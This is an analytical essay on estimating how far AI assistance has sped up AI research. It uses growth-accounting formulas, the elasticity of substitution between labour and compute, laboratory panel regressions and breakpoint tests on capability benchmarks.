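Here *a* is the weight on labour. Adding 1 per cent to labour adds about *a* per cent to research effort, and doubling both inputs doubles the effort. AI assistance multiplies labour by a factor called the researcher uplift. An uplift of 4 has the same effect on research effort as quadrupling staff hours without AI.

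Under this definition, fourfold uplift means that researchers think, write and meet four times as fast. This is worth much more than having four times as many researchers, because large teams have to coordinate and some of their work overlaps. Uplift also differs from how much longer this week's work would have taken without AI. Staff do some tasks only because AI has made them quick, and those tasks are worth less than the hours they would have taken by hand.

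### From researcher uplift to overall progress

Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on this model in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026. Several later analyses use the same formula:

research pace = uplift^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

All three quantities are ratios. The research pace is relative to what it would be without AI assistance, and experiment compute is relative to what the laboratory would have had on its earlier trend. Greenblatt also assumes that better algorithms supply about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the remaining third. AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic part, so:

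overall progress = 2/3 × research pace + 1/3

With an uplift of 4 and experiment compute on trend, research runs 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. The pace of overall progress is two thirds of the research pace plus one third, so overall progress runs about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress requires a research pace of 2.5, which takes an uplift of about 5.3.

Using the same exponents, METR researcher Kwa (2026) found that doubling the pace of research alone takes an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities, including gains from bigger training runs, so the relevant figure is the 5.3 needed to double overall progress.

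Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows what these exponents imply if experiment compute stays on trend. The last column uses a share of one half instead of two-thirds, as in Anthropic's 81-fold example.

| Exponent on labour | Research pace at an uplift of 4 | Overall progress at an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double progress (algorithms supply two thirds) | Uplift needed to double progress (algorithms supply half) |
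|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The required uplift ranges from under 4 to almost 40, so the choice of constants matters more than any likely error in measuring uplift. An uplift of 4 more than doubles overall progress if the exponent is 0.7, but adds about a third if it is 0.3.

Spending data give some help in estimating the exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for cognitive labour because labour accounts for around 70 per cent of US research and development spending, but most of that research needs far fewer chips than AI research does. OpenAI's spending is a closer match. Compute made up about 42 per cent of its research and development expenses in 2025, which would put the weight on everything else at 0.58, very close to Greenblatt's 0.55. This is only mild support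 for Greenblatt's figure, because OpenAI's compute spending includes final training runs and the other 58 per cent includes data as well as staff.

The share of progress that comes from algorithms is just as uncertain. The 700-fold gain on GPT-2 is about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year. By these figures, algorithms supplied a little under 40 per cent of the growth in effective compute. Doubling overall progress would then require a research pace of about 3.5 and an uplift of about 10. Greenblatt's figure of two thirds may be closer to the truth, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the measure leaves out everything researchers do after basic training to make a model more useful.

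Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives reasons to distrust all such splits. Relaxing the statistical assumptions behind some estimates of algorithmic progress could change those estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured progress may come from better data. Some may also come from a few innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. In that case, the gain depends on methods and training compute together, and there is no unique way to divide it between them, such as two thirds to one and a third to the other.

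### Anthropic's estimate of the uplift it would need

In April 2026, in the document that accompanied its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic reported a productivity uplift of about 4 from a survey of its staff. The company estimated that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would take roughly ten times that uplift.

Multiplying 10 by 4 gives an uplift of 40, which in Greenblatt's formula makes research 7.6 times as fast and overall progress 5.4 times as fast. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold, so an uplift of 40 is somewhat too large for it. Still, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, below Greenblatt's range for it, for an uplift of 40 to do no more than double progress. Greenblatt was therefore very sceptical of the statement, and added that the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, seemed to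 require an uplift of only about 8.

Anthropic's figure could be reconciled with the formula in three ways. First, if algorithms supply half of progress and labour has an exponent of 0.3, the required uplift is 39, almost exactly what the company said, though both values are pessimistic. Second, the uplift at Anthropic may have been much lower than 4. Greenblatt guessed about 1.55, and ten times that is 15.5, which doubles progress if the exponent on labour is about one third. Third, the survey may have recorded a general impression of usefulness, as Greenblatt suggests, so an answer of 40 would not mean an uplift of 40 as the formula defines it.

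The dispute affects how to interpret METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled. If doubling the pace required ten times April's uplift, either uplift rose about tenfold by October or something besides AI assistance caused much of the acceleration. With Greenblatt's constants and a starting uplift of 4, a one-third increase in uplift would have been enough to double the pace.

### Running the model backwards

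The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the uplift that would explain an observed acceleration. Cotra did this in November 2026, starting from METR's finding. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress was running 2 to 3 times as fast. This range is slightly wider than the 2.5 to 3 given earlier, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI had caused.

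To convert algorithmic progress into labour, Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which means an exponent of 0.5. Reversing the formula then means squaring, so a research pace of 2 to 3 requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives a slightly lower range, from 3.5 to 7.4. Reversing the formula also magnifies any error in the exponent. An exponent of 0.7 gives a range of 2.7 to 4.8, and 0.3 gives 10 to 39.

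Cotra then raised the estimate to perhaps 10, because ideas become harder to find. This adjustment uses the research formula's β, which the forward calculation omits. Greenblatt's conversion gives the pace at one moment, before the easier discoveries have run out. A laboratory that sustains a faster pace uses up those discoveries sooner, while its staff and chips keep growing at the old rate, so the uplift from AI assistance must keep rising to maintain that pace.

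The size of this effect can be roughly estimated. Kwa notes that tripling compute each year raises research effort by about 1.6 times a year, since 3^0.45 is 1.6. Suppose this growth was just enough to keep progress steady before AI assistance. Then each ordinary year of algorithmic progress makes further progress about 1.6 times as hard. At 2.5 times the normal pace, a laboratory makes 1.25 years' worth of discoveries in six months, which is 0.75 years' worth more than usual. That extra progress makes research about 1.4 times harder than compute growth can offset. With Greenblatt's exponents, the uplift required to sustain this pace rises from 5.3 at the start to about 10 after six months and about 20 after a year.

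That matches Cotra's figure for an acceleration several months old, though the match depends on the assumptions. Hiring also helped keep progress steady in the past. Including it in the calculation would mean that ideas were getting harder to find at an even faster rate, which would raise the required uplift. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain and considers substantially higher or lower values plausible.

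Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They calculate that this loop can keep accelerating without more staff or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. From reported uplifts among AI engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents, and they see signs that it has been increasing. By this estimate, AI assistance could have sped up progress a great deal by September 2026 but could not yet keep it accelerating without more staff or chips.

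The backward calculation cannot show that AI caused the doubling, because that is its starting assumption. Whatever part of the acceleration Cotra assigns to AI becomes labour uplift, just as unmeasured growth becomes technology in Solow's method. The calculation is useful as a consistency check. If researchers turned out to have an uplift of only 2, AI assistance alone could not have doubled progress under these assumptions, and the other inputs would have to explain part of the doubling.

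### Different explanations for the same acceleration

Experiment compute is the most important of those other inputs. Cotra's calculation assumes that it stayed on its earlier trend, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this. If compute departed from that trend, the same observed acceleration is consistent with very different amounts of AI assistance.

The table below uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes that research runs 2.5 times as fast as it otherwise would, which is enough to double overall progress if training compute stays on trend. The last column gives the share of the speed-up from researcher uplift, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the labour and compute shares add up to 100 per cent.

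| Researcher uplift | Experiment compute relative to trend | Research pace | Share from uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 55% |
| 1.55 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 26% |
| 1 (no AI effect) | 7.7 | 2.5 | 0% |

Every row would produce the same capability scores. More benchmarks or more precise scores would not help the analyst choose between the rows, because both unknowns are inputs. This is the same identification problem as in the invented laboratory, and it remains even though the formula and its constants are now known exactly. The analyst has one equation with two unknowns, and needs a separate measurement of either uplift or experiment compute.

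The middle rows are plausible. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a laboratory has a strong incentive to raise its experiment compute in proportion to uplift, as in the row with 2.5 for both. In the table, all of that added compute counts as compute's contribution, even if the laboratory bought it only because AI had made its researchers more productive.

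The analyst must also decide what growth in a laboratory's compute counts as "on trend", and an ordinary disagreement about this can change the required uplift by almost a third. Suppose that Anthropic's experiment compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025, as its total compute did by Epoch AI's estimates. If it would normally have tripled, it ended the year at 1.9 times its trend, and a 2.5-fold research pace would need an uplift of 3.1. If it would normally have quadrupled, in line with the growth in Anthropic's compute spending that You reports, it ended the year at 1.4 times its trend, and the uplift would have to be about 4.

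Anthropic has published its compute allocation for only one week, so there is no trend to compare against. A series that began before coding agents and separated experiments from final training runs would considerably narrow the choice among these rows.

### When more labour cannot replace compute

The calculations so far have used a Cobb-Douglas function, in which enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. Real research may be less flexible. A researcher can plan experiments more carefully or test an idea on a smaller model, but the idea eventually has to run on chips.

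Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how far the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes. If a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads laboratories to use 1 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is 1, and the function is Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can replace one with the other fairly easily. Below 1, they are complements, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. The constant-elasticity form, often called CES, covers all these cases. With Greenblatt's weights it is:

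research pace = (0.55 × uplift^*r* + 0.45 × compute^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, *r* is −1, and the formula treats research like a project in which staff work for 55 days and then wait 45 days for their experiments to finish. If AI makes the staff four times as fast, their work takes about 14 days but the wait is unchanged. The project then takes 59 days instead of 100, so research runs 1.7 times as fast, compared with 2.15 under Cobb-Douglas. Even if the staff needed no time at all, the project would still take 45 days, so without extra compute, research could never run more than about 2.2 times as fast.

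Doubling overall progress requires a research pace of 2.5. With σ at 0.5 and experiment compute on trend, no amount of AI assistance could achieve that pace. The next table gives the results for other values.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research pace at an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed for a pace of 2.5 | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.2 | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.15 | 5.3 | No limit |
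| 0.8 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 14 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | Impossible | 2.2 |

The value of σ makes little difference for small uplifts but matters more as uplift grows, especially near the limit, where a small change in σ can make a demanding requirement impossible to meet. Complementarity also helps distinguish between the explanations in the previous table, because they no longer give the same research pace. With σ at 0.5, an uplift of 5.3 and no extra compute gives a pace of 1.8, while an uplift of 1.55 with 4.5 times the trend compute gives 2.2. Only the balanced case, with 2.5 times as much of both, still gives 2.5. If labour and compute are strong complements, a large acceleration is therefore evidence that experiment compute grew too.

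Researchers' accounts suggest that labour and compute are to some extent complements. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint on faster progress. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant AI labour would not speed things up enormously. These are judgements about a hypothetical future, and researchers who wait for compute every day may underestimate how much compute better planning could save.

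The history of the field seems to be evidence against strong complementarity between compute and labour. For years, laboratories have increased their compute far faster than their staff. If the two had to grow together, researchers should by now be scarce relative to compute, and adding more labour should speed up research enormously. Greenblatt thinks research is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for changes of less than 30-fold.

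Whitfill and Wu offer a possible answer to this objection. As frontier models grow, the experiments needed to improve them may have to grow as well. The relevant measure of compute would then be the number of near-frontier-size experiments a laboratory can run, which they calculate by dividing its research compute by its training compute. If both grow tenfold, the laboratory can run no more of these experiments than before, so compute can stay scarce however much of it the laboratory buys. In their data, they estimate that labour and compute are strong substitutes when they count raw compute, but almost perfect complements when they count near-frontier experiments.

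## Comparisons across laboratories

The constants in Greenblatt's formula and the elasticity of substitution are partly guesses. Data from several laboratories could in principle replace these guesses with estimates, because laboratories have added compute, staff and AI tools at different rates. But laboratories also differ in many other ways, which makes the estimation difficult.

### Panels and fixed effects

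A panel is a dataset that follows the same units, here laboratories, over several periods. It lets an analyst remove two kinds of influence without measuring them. A developer fixed effect is a separate constant for each laboratory that absorbs whatever stays the same about it throughout, such as an unusually strong founding team. A period fixed effect is a constant that all laboratories share in a given period, and it absorbs whatever helps them all at once, such as a published discovery.

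Suppose laboratory A scores 110 in one year and 125 in the next, while laboratory B goes from 100 to 108, and only A adopts coding agents between the two years. The developer effects remove A's initial lead of 10 points. The period effect removes the 8 points that B gained, on the assumption that A would have gained them too. The remaining 7 points reflect the agents and anything else that only A did that year, such as buying more chips. If B had also adopted agents and both had gained 15 points, the same calculation would give zero, even if agents had caused most of the gain.

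### Compute, shared methods and "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied fixed effects to 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading developers have proprietary techniques that others lack or simply train with more compute. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and estimated this equation:

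log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. Each percentage point counts for more near 0 or 100 per cent, where scores are harder to move. The logarithm of compute is to base 10, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The data fall into three periods of nine to twelve months. Ten major developers each have their own effect, and the others form three groups by size.

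Dividing an effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. The effect for the last period, relative to the first, is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to reach the same score.

| Term | What it absorbs | Equivalent multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|
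| Period effect | Better methods that all developers share | 7.5, from the first period to the last |
| Developer effect | Lasting advantages of one developer | From 2.3 (DeepSeek) to about 61 (Microsoft and Nvidia), relative to small developers |
| Residual | Everything else about a model | 41, between the 90th and 10th percentiles within major developers |

These multiples are less reliable than they look. The effect for the middle period is 0.70, almost the same as for the last period, so all the measured shared progress came between the first period and the second. When Mertens and colleagues used only the 122 models from major developers, the effect for the last period fell to 0.31, which is equivalent to about 2.2 times the compute and statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

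The developer effects are least precise for the laboratories that matter most here. OpenAI's effect corresponds to about 10 times the compute of a small developer, but given its standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from a fifth to more than 500 times. Anthropic and xAI have similar ranges. Microsoft's and Nvidia's high figures may partly reflect distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model's compute figure leaves out the larger model's compute, so the small model looks more efficient than the whole process was. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another study of how benchmark performance depends on compute, excludes distilled models from its analysis of final training runs.

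Mertens and colleagues divided the variation in scores among the terms using a Shapley decomposition, which handles overlap between terms. Suppose compute alone explains 50 per cent of the variation and developer effects then add 10. If developer effects are entered first instead, they might explain 30 per cent, with compute adding another 30. The Shapley method averages over every possible order, which gives compute 40 per cent and developers 20. Averaging is a fair convention for splitting the overlap, but it can't establish which term is responsible for it.

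Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation, period and developer effects together explain about 21 per cent, and 47 per cent is unexplained. Among major developers, compute explains 45 per cent.

The paper's best-known result, that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation. Mertens and colleagues compared the sizes of the estimated terms for the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute made up 77 per cent of the total for Llama 2 and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5.

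The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, which added 2.9, more than the entire gain. Shared methods added 0.7 and developer effects 0.3, while the residual subtracted 1.3. The negative residual means that GPT-4.5 performed worse for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 did relative to Meta's.

Part of that negative residual may come from an error in the data, because the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the residual would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5. Compute would still be the largest term. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without such estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the best model of the last period. Compute then accounted for 1.5 of a gain of about 1.8. The conclusion that compute was the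 main source of progress at the frontier in these years is therefore fairly robust, although its exact share depends on which compute figures are used.

Methods mattered more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, and shared methods and developer effects contributed about equally to the fall.

### Where AI assistance would appear

AI assistance has no term of its own in this equation. If it helped all laboratories equally and at the same time, its effect would be included in the period effects, along with those of published discoveries and better data. If one laboratory benefited more than the rest throughout, the extra benefit would be included in its developer effect. If a laboratory pulled ahead partway through, its new advantage would mostly appear in the residuals of its later models, because its developer effect is constant. Those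 residuals also include the effects of fine-tuning choices, specialisation and luck. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that residuals capture changing developer effects, but they had too few models to estimate those changes separately. Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 would also appear mostly in the residuals.

The estimated effect of compute could even include some of the effect of AI assistance. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If AI-assisted research produces a promising method and the laboratory responds with a larger training run, compute and the quality of its methods rise together. A regression that includes compute but not the quality of methods will then attribute part of the method's effect to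 compute.

The regression can also overstate progress in methods, because a laboratory with much better methods may not need a large run to beat its rivals. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The regression's estimate was 16.5 per cent when compute and the hidden quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much hidden quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume, but errors of this size would be larger than most plausible effects of AI assistance.

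The equation also assumes that a better method multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many methods may instead help more as compute grows. In that case, methods that mainly help large models would make the effect of compute look larger. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the coefficient on compute had changed over time. It rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the increase was smaller than its standard error and not statistically significant. With estimates this imprecise, the test could easily have missed a real change.

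AI assistance could have caused a speed-up even if compute did account for 80 or 90 per cent of progress. A laboratory might gain 8 points a year from larger training runs and 2 from better methods, so that compute supplies 80 per cent of its progress. If AI assistance then raises the gain from methods to 7 points, progress accelerates from 10 points a year to 15. Compute still supplies more than half of the total but none of the acceleration, because its contribution stayed at 8. The study by Mertens and colleagues divides up the level of performance and its growth over about two years, whereas the dispute over 2026 is about a change in the rate of growth.

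Their sample also ends too early to settle that dispute. The last models date from March 2025, when coding agents were only beginning to spread, and even in February 2026 Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research work. The sample also leaves out ten reasoning models because the data do not record how much compute they use while answering. The faster trend began with those models. When Mertens and colleagues included them, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. The study is most useful for understanding the period before AI systems did much of the research.

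### Staff and experiment compute

Mertens and colleagues relate a model's score to the compute used to train it. To learn where better methods come from, an analyst has to relate those methods to research inputs by estimating what economists call an idea production function. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to do this with the Jones model, in which research effort has an exponent λ and ideas become harder to find at a rate that depends on β.

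The simplest method divides the growth of output by the growth of research input. US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew by 5.15 per cent, which gives a return of 0.27. Under steady growth this ratio equals λ/β, but it does not determine either exponent separately. Researchers try to estimate the two separately with regression and more elaborate statistical models, or start from prior assumptions when data are scarce.

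The separation failed with the US data, in which productivity and the number of researchers had a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues multiply the sample size by one minus the square of the correlation, which reduced 67 years of data to the equivalent of about 3. They could not even reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

Erdil and colleagues had more success with Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers log every test they run, and the number of tests per day did not simply rise in step with the engine's efficiency. Using about 255 observations, the researchers found statistically significant evidence that more testing led to faster progress, with a return of 0.83. Dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times as much. But people may have run more tests when progress looked promising,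 and the researchers found no good way to correct for that.

Whitfill and Wu avoided the problem of measuring progress by studying what laboratories bought. If a laboratory minimises its costs, its purchases should follow this equation:

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

The slope is σ, the elasticity of substitution. To count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, Whitfill and Wu used a version of the equation that also includes the training compute of the laboratory's models.

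The dataset had 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The staff numbers came from a business database and included people outside research. Wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years came from company accounts, and the rest from job postings, salary websites and similar sources. All the regressions with more than one laboratory included a fixed effect for each laboratory.

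| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity below zero is impossible in the theory, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all their tests. However, changing how they calculated compute prices lowered the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes.

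The same purchases can support both answers, depending on whether they are measured in compute or in experiments. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and a laboratory with a constant staff buys ten times as much of it for research. Measured in compute, this implies a σ of about 3.3. But suppose frontier models also grew tenfold. A near-frontier experiment now takes ten times the compute at half the price, so it costs five times as much, and the laboratory runs as many as before. Measured in experiments, the laboratory did not respond to a fivefold price increase, which implies a σ of zero.

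The near-frontier estimates have a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every laboratory and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, so the estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimates could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. The ratio itself is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three.

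The disagreement greatly affects growth accounting. With Greenblatt's weights and no extra compute, a researcher uplift of 4 makes research about 2.5 times as fast if σ is 2.58, and no faster if σ is zero. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* recounts an earlier debate that drew on an elasticity of 0.7 from US manufacturing. With the same weights and compute, that value would cap the pace of research at about 6.4 times normal.

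Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025, so neither of their estimates measures AI assistance directly. An AI agent that can run thousands of small tests might replace compute more easily or less easily than a human researcher can. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Later work still cites the findings mainly as a warning. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves that bottleneck out of its model.

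### The regression an ideal study would run

An ideal study would combine the two approaches, using capability as the outcome and all the research inputs as explanations:

capability gain = *a* × growth of compute + *b* × growth of research staff + *c* × growth of AI use + laboratory effect + period effect + error

Each observation would cover one laboratory over, say, half a year, with training and experiment compute as separate inputs if possible. AI use would have to be measured over an earlier period than the gain, since a new model reflects research done months before. The coefficient *c* would be the effect of AI assistance. Public data on these inputs are far too poor for this regression, which would have problems even with perfect records.

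One limitation is the small number of laboratories. Perhaps ten train models near the frontier, and over three years they would provide 60 half-yearly observations. Estimating the fixed effects and three slopes uses up 18 of these, which leaves 42. If growth in AI use has a correlation of 0.9 with growth in the other inputs, the rule from Erdil and colleagues reduces the 42 to about 8.

By a rough calculation, the study would miss any speed-up much smaller than 30 per cent. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of about 2 points for one score, and so nearly 3 for the difference between two. With 8 effective observations, the standard error of *c* is then about 1 point for each standard deviation of growth in AI use. A laboratory whose AI use grew one standard deviation faster than the others' would have to gain about 2 extra points per half-year before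 the regression could detect it, which is about 30 per cent of the recent frontier trend of 7 points per half-year.

More data would make the estimate of *c* more precise but would not solve the problem with period effects. If all ten laboratories adopt equally good coding agents in the same half-year, the period effects absorb the whole benefit, and *c* reflects only the remaining differences in adoption. Without period effects, *c* would include everything else that changed at the same time, such as the arrival of reasoning models. The choice of laboratories also matters. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration, for example, was lower when it included other laboratories' models.

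Copying between laboratories also makes the effect of AI assistance look smaller than it is. Suppose AI-assisted discoveries add 6 points to one laboratory's score, and a rival that uses no AI gains 3 points by copying some of them. The difference between the two is 3 points, so the regression estimate is half the true effect. Mertens and colleagues found evidence of shared progress and of lasting differences between developers, which suggests that copying is common but incomplete.

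If ideas spread this easily, it is also unclear whose research should count as the input. Erdil and colleagues describe the same problem in chess, where an analyst could count the few people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. Douglas and Verstyuk used totals for the whole field, so copying between laboratories could not distort their results, but this left them with only one observation per year. They considered several decades of such data a small sample, which is one reason they used a model with very few parameters to estimate.

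Researchers who change employers take methods with them, which has the same effect as copying and makes *c* too small. Their moves can also make *c* too large if the strongest researchers prefer laboratories with the best AI tools. Those laboratories will then improve faster partly because they hired stronger researchers, a difference that a staff count does not measure.

Wealth is probably the most damaging confounder. A laboratory that suddenly earns more can buy chips, recruit staff and give every researcher a large budget for AI agents within the same few months. The laboratory effect removes advantages a laboratory has always had, but not those that came with the new money. Anthropic's first-half revenue rose about fifteenfold between 2025 and 2026, as its use of AI agents grew rapidly. If the analyst's figures for compute or staff miss part of what the money bought, *c* will include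 some of that part's effect.

Whitfill suggests two remedies for problems of this kind, random assignment and instrumental variables. Random assignment would be hard to arrange between competing companies, but a single company could do it between teams, and a large laboratory may have many more teams than there are laboratories to compare. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, and suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human staff. Randomizing AI labour would come close to measuring the effect of AI assistance, although teams in one company copy from each other even more freely than rival companies do.

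The easiest proposal to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little from doubling either input alone but a great deal from doubling both, that would suggest that researchers and compute are strong complements, and that AI assistance needs extra compute to have much effect. The answers would only be opinions, but they would come from people who regularly decide whether a project needs another researcher or more chips.

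## Changes in the slope of capability trends

Laboratories differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about the effect of AI assistance, so an analyst can instead compare the whole field, or a single laboratory, with its own past. If scores rose at a steady rate and then began to rise faster, the date of the acceleration rules out some possible causes.

### Finding a break and using its date

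An analyst can test for a change in slope by fitting one straight line to the scores, then fitting a second line whose slope may change at some date, called the breakpoint. The second line always fits at least as well because it has more parameters, so a closer fit is weak evidence of a real change. Analysts can account for this by applying a statistical penalty for each extra parameter, or by fitting both lines to the early data only and checking which better predicts the later data. They need to be especially careful if they choose the breakpoint after looking at the scores, since one of a dozen possible dates will often look like a turning point by chance.

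Coding agents that spread in 2025 can't have caused a break in a capability trend in 2024. A break in 2026 would be weaker evidence that they caused it, because chips, budgets and staff were growing then too. Any cause also has to come some months before the break, since a new model reflects earlier research. The date of a break is often uncertain by several months, because only a few models a year set a new record.

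### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies these methods to four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It grows roughly exponentially, so Epoch AI used its logarithm.

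Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. Three are made of straight lines: a single line, a line with at most one break, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five get steeper over time, some only slightly. The steepest is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI then tested each curve on scores that had not been used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured their errors on later models. It then added the remaining observations one at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors again after each. The main criterion was the average error over the six months following each fit. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a laboratory that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster, and reached the same broad conclusions each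 time.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate of growth.

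WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers automatically in these fields, so laboratories can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. A general speed-up in research would probably have raised scores more evenly. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change in slope.

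In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI scores began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster that October. The first reasoning models appeared between those dates, in September.

The size of the ECI acceleration depends heavily on where the earlier period begins. In Epoch AI's data, the best score was 109 in mid-December 2021, 119 in March 2022, 127 in April 2024 and 154 in November 2025. Progress after April 2024 averaged almost 17 points a year. That is about twice the earlier rate if the earlier period starts in December 2021 (about 8 points a year), and about four times the earlier rate if it starts in March 2022 (about 4 points a year). Fitting a line to all the record-setting models is more reliable than drawing one between two of them, but an unusually good or bad model near the start can still change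 the baseline considerably.

### A faster baseline for measuring AI's effect

On any of these dates, the acceleration came before coding agents were in wide use. According to Kwa, Anthropic uses 2021–2024 as the baseline from before the change when it reports how much more code its staff now produce. AI assistance therefore can't explain much of a break in 2024. Reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and more computation when answering all arrived within a few months of each other, and Epoch AI doesn't try to separate their effects.

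Any later effect of AI assistance therefore has to be measured against the faster trend. The ECI rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose it rises by 21 points in some future year. Measured against the old rate, progress would be 3.5 times as fast, with 15 extra points to explain. Measured against the newer rate, it would be 1.5 times as fast, and AI assistance could account for at most 7 points, assuming that the newer rate would otherwise have continued.

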